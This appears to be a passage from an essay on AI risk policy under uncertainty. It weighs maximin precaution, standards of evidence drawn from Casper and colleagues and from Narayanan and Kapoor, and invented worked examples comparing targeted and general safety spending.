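Maximin favours restriction because its worst case is a loss of $100 billion, rather than $1,000 billion. It does so even if the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, in which case the society would give up $40 billion for almost no benefit. Restriction has the better expected value only if the chance exceeds about 4.3 percent. Sunstein accepts that the rule can be too demanding, and recommends considering how bad the worst case is and how much it costs to avoid.

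The rule also depends on which outcomes are listed. Suppose someone points out that restricted release might delay a vaccine during a severe pandemic, at a cost of $2,000 billion. Maximin now favours unrestricted release. This kind of precaution doesn't need probabilities, but under deep ambiguity, adding one more imagined disaster to the list can reverse its recommendation.

An article in Scientific American argues against shutting AI down as a precaution. It accepts that extinction is possible, but calls the catastrophe "highly uncertain" and says that a shutdown makes sense only for people who care little about the benefits of AI. But an uncertain catastrophe could still be likely, and a delay would postpone the benefits without giving up all of them. The argument is strong against a permanent ban, but much weaker against a six-month wait for better safeguards.

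Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. But the people exposed to a risky release did not consent to it, and they may also reasonably reject the developer's belief that it is safe. The principle gives a government a reason to explain its restrictions, but it does not show that doing nothing is fairer.

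### How much evidence to wait for

Stephen Casper, who worked on the Belfer Center's pre-mortem, thinks calls to wait for evidence are often less neutral than they sound. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. A biased score from one model is much easier to document than a gradual loss of accountability across many institutions, so regulators who respond only to documented harms will keep focusing on the kinds that are easy to document.

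Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. The warnings about their products turned out to be right, as in the European Environment Agency's asbestos case, so these examples cannot show how often delay is a mistake. Also, a company's motive for requesting evidence does not make the request unreasonable.

Casper and colleagues avoid most of this problem with their main recommendation, which is that governments begin with rules that produce evidence. They list 15 regulatory goals for doing so. Incident reports and outside examinations of a model can reveal a danger or show that a fear was unfounded. Requiring them is far less burdensome than a ban, so it needs less justification.

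Narayanan and Kapoor agree. They want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself, and complain that researchers know surprisingly little about how criminals use AI. People with such different expectations still support many of the same rules. They would probably disagree again once the evidence came in, since Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that data will resolve the deepest disputes about AI.

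Gathering evidence, like monitoring, helps little when the first sign of a harm is the catastrophe itself. A government then has to decide based on capabilities and scenarios, or accept the risk.

### Targeted or general measures: an invented choice

A government that does decide to spend money early must still choose between preparing for the harms on its list and preparing for anything. Suppose it can afford one of two programmes. Targeted measures would cut the losses from named harms by 60 percent but do nothing about the rest. General measures would cut all losses by 25 percent. If s is the share of total expected loss that comes from named harms, the targeted programme is better when

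$$0.60\,s > 0.25 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s > \frac{0.25}{0.60} \approx 0.42$$

So the government should choose targeted measures if named harms make up more than about 42 percent of the expected loss. The government knows how many harms are on its list, but not what share of the loss they account for, because the total includes harms nobody has described.

In the example used earlier to illustrate Carpenter and colleagues' model, whether targeted or general measures save more depends on the frequency of a catastrophe that nobody has imagined. Observed and imagined catastrophes cost $0.6 billion a year, out of a true total of $2.6 billion, so s is 23 percent. Targeted measures would save $0.36 billion and general ones $0.65 billion. If the unimagined catastrophe happened once in 1,000 years instead of once in 200, the total would fall to $1 billion and s would rise to 60 percent. Targeted measures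 would still save $0.36 billion, but general ones would save only $0.25 billion.

The government might be able to split the money between the two options. In many programmes the first dollars do the most good, so suppose that half the money achieves about two thirds of the effect. The split would then provide a 40 percent cut in named harms and a 17 percent cut in all harms. The table shows the resulting reduction in total expected loss.

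| Share of loss from named harms | Targeted only | General only | Half the money on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 25% | 24% |
| 42% | 25% | 25% | 31% |
| 70% | 42% | 25% | 40% |
| 90% | 54% | 25% | 47% |

Splitting the money is best in the second row and nearly best in the first and third. It does worse in the last row, where a government confident in its list would do better to follow the list. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that stay useful if their main assumptions fail, and the split meets that test under these invented numbers. It would lose its advantage if half-funded measures barely worked, as with a sea wall that protects only half of a town.

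The government could also pay people to describe more harms. If new scenarios raised the named share of the total loss from 30 to 50 percent, and targeted measures worked equally well against the added harms, those measures would cut the total loss by 30 percent instead of 18, which is more than the general programme would. But officials could not observe this increase, because they would still not know the size of the losses missing from their list.
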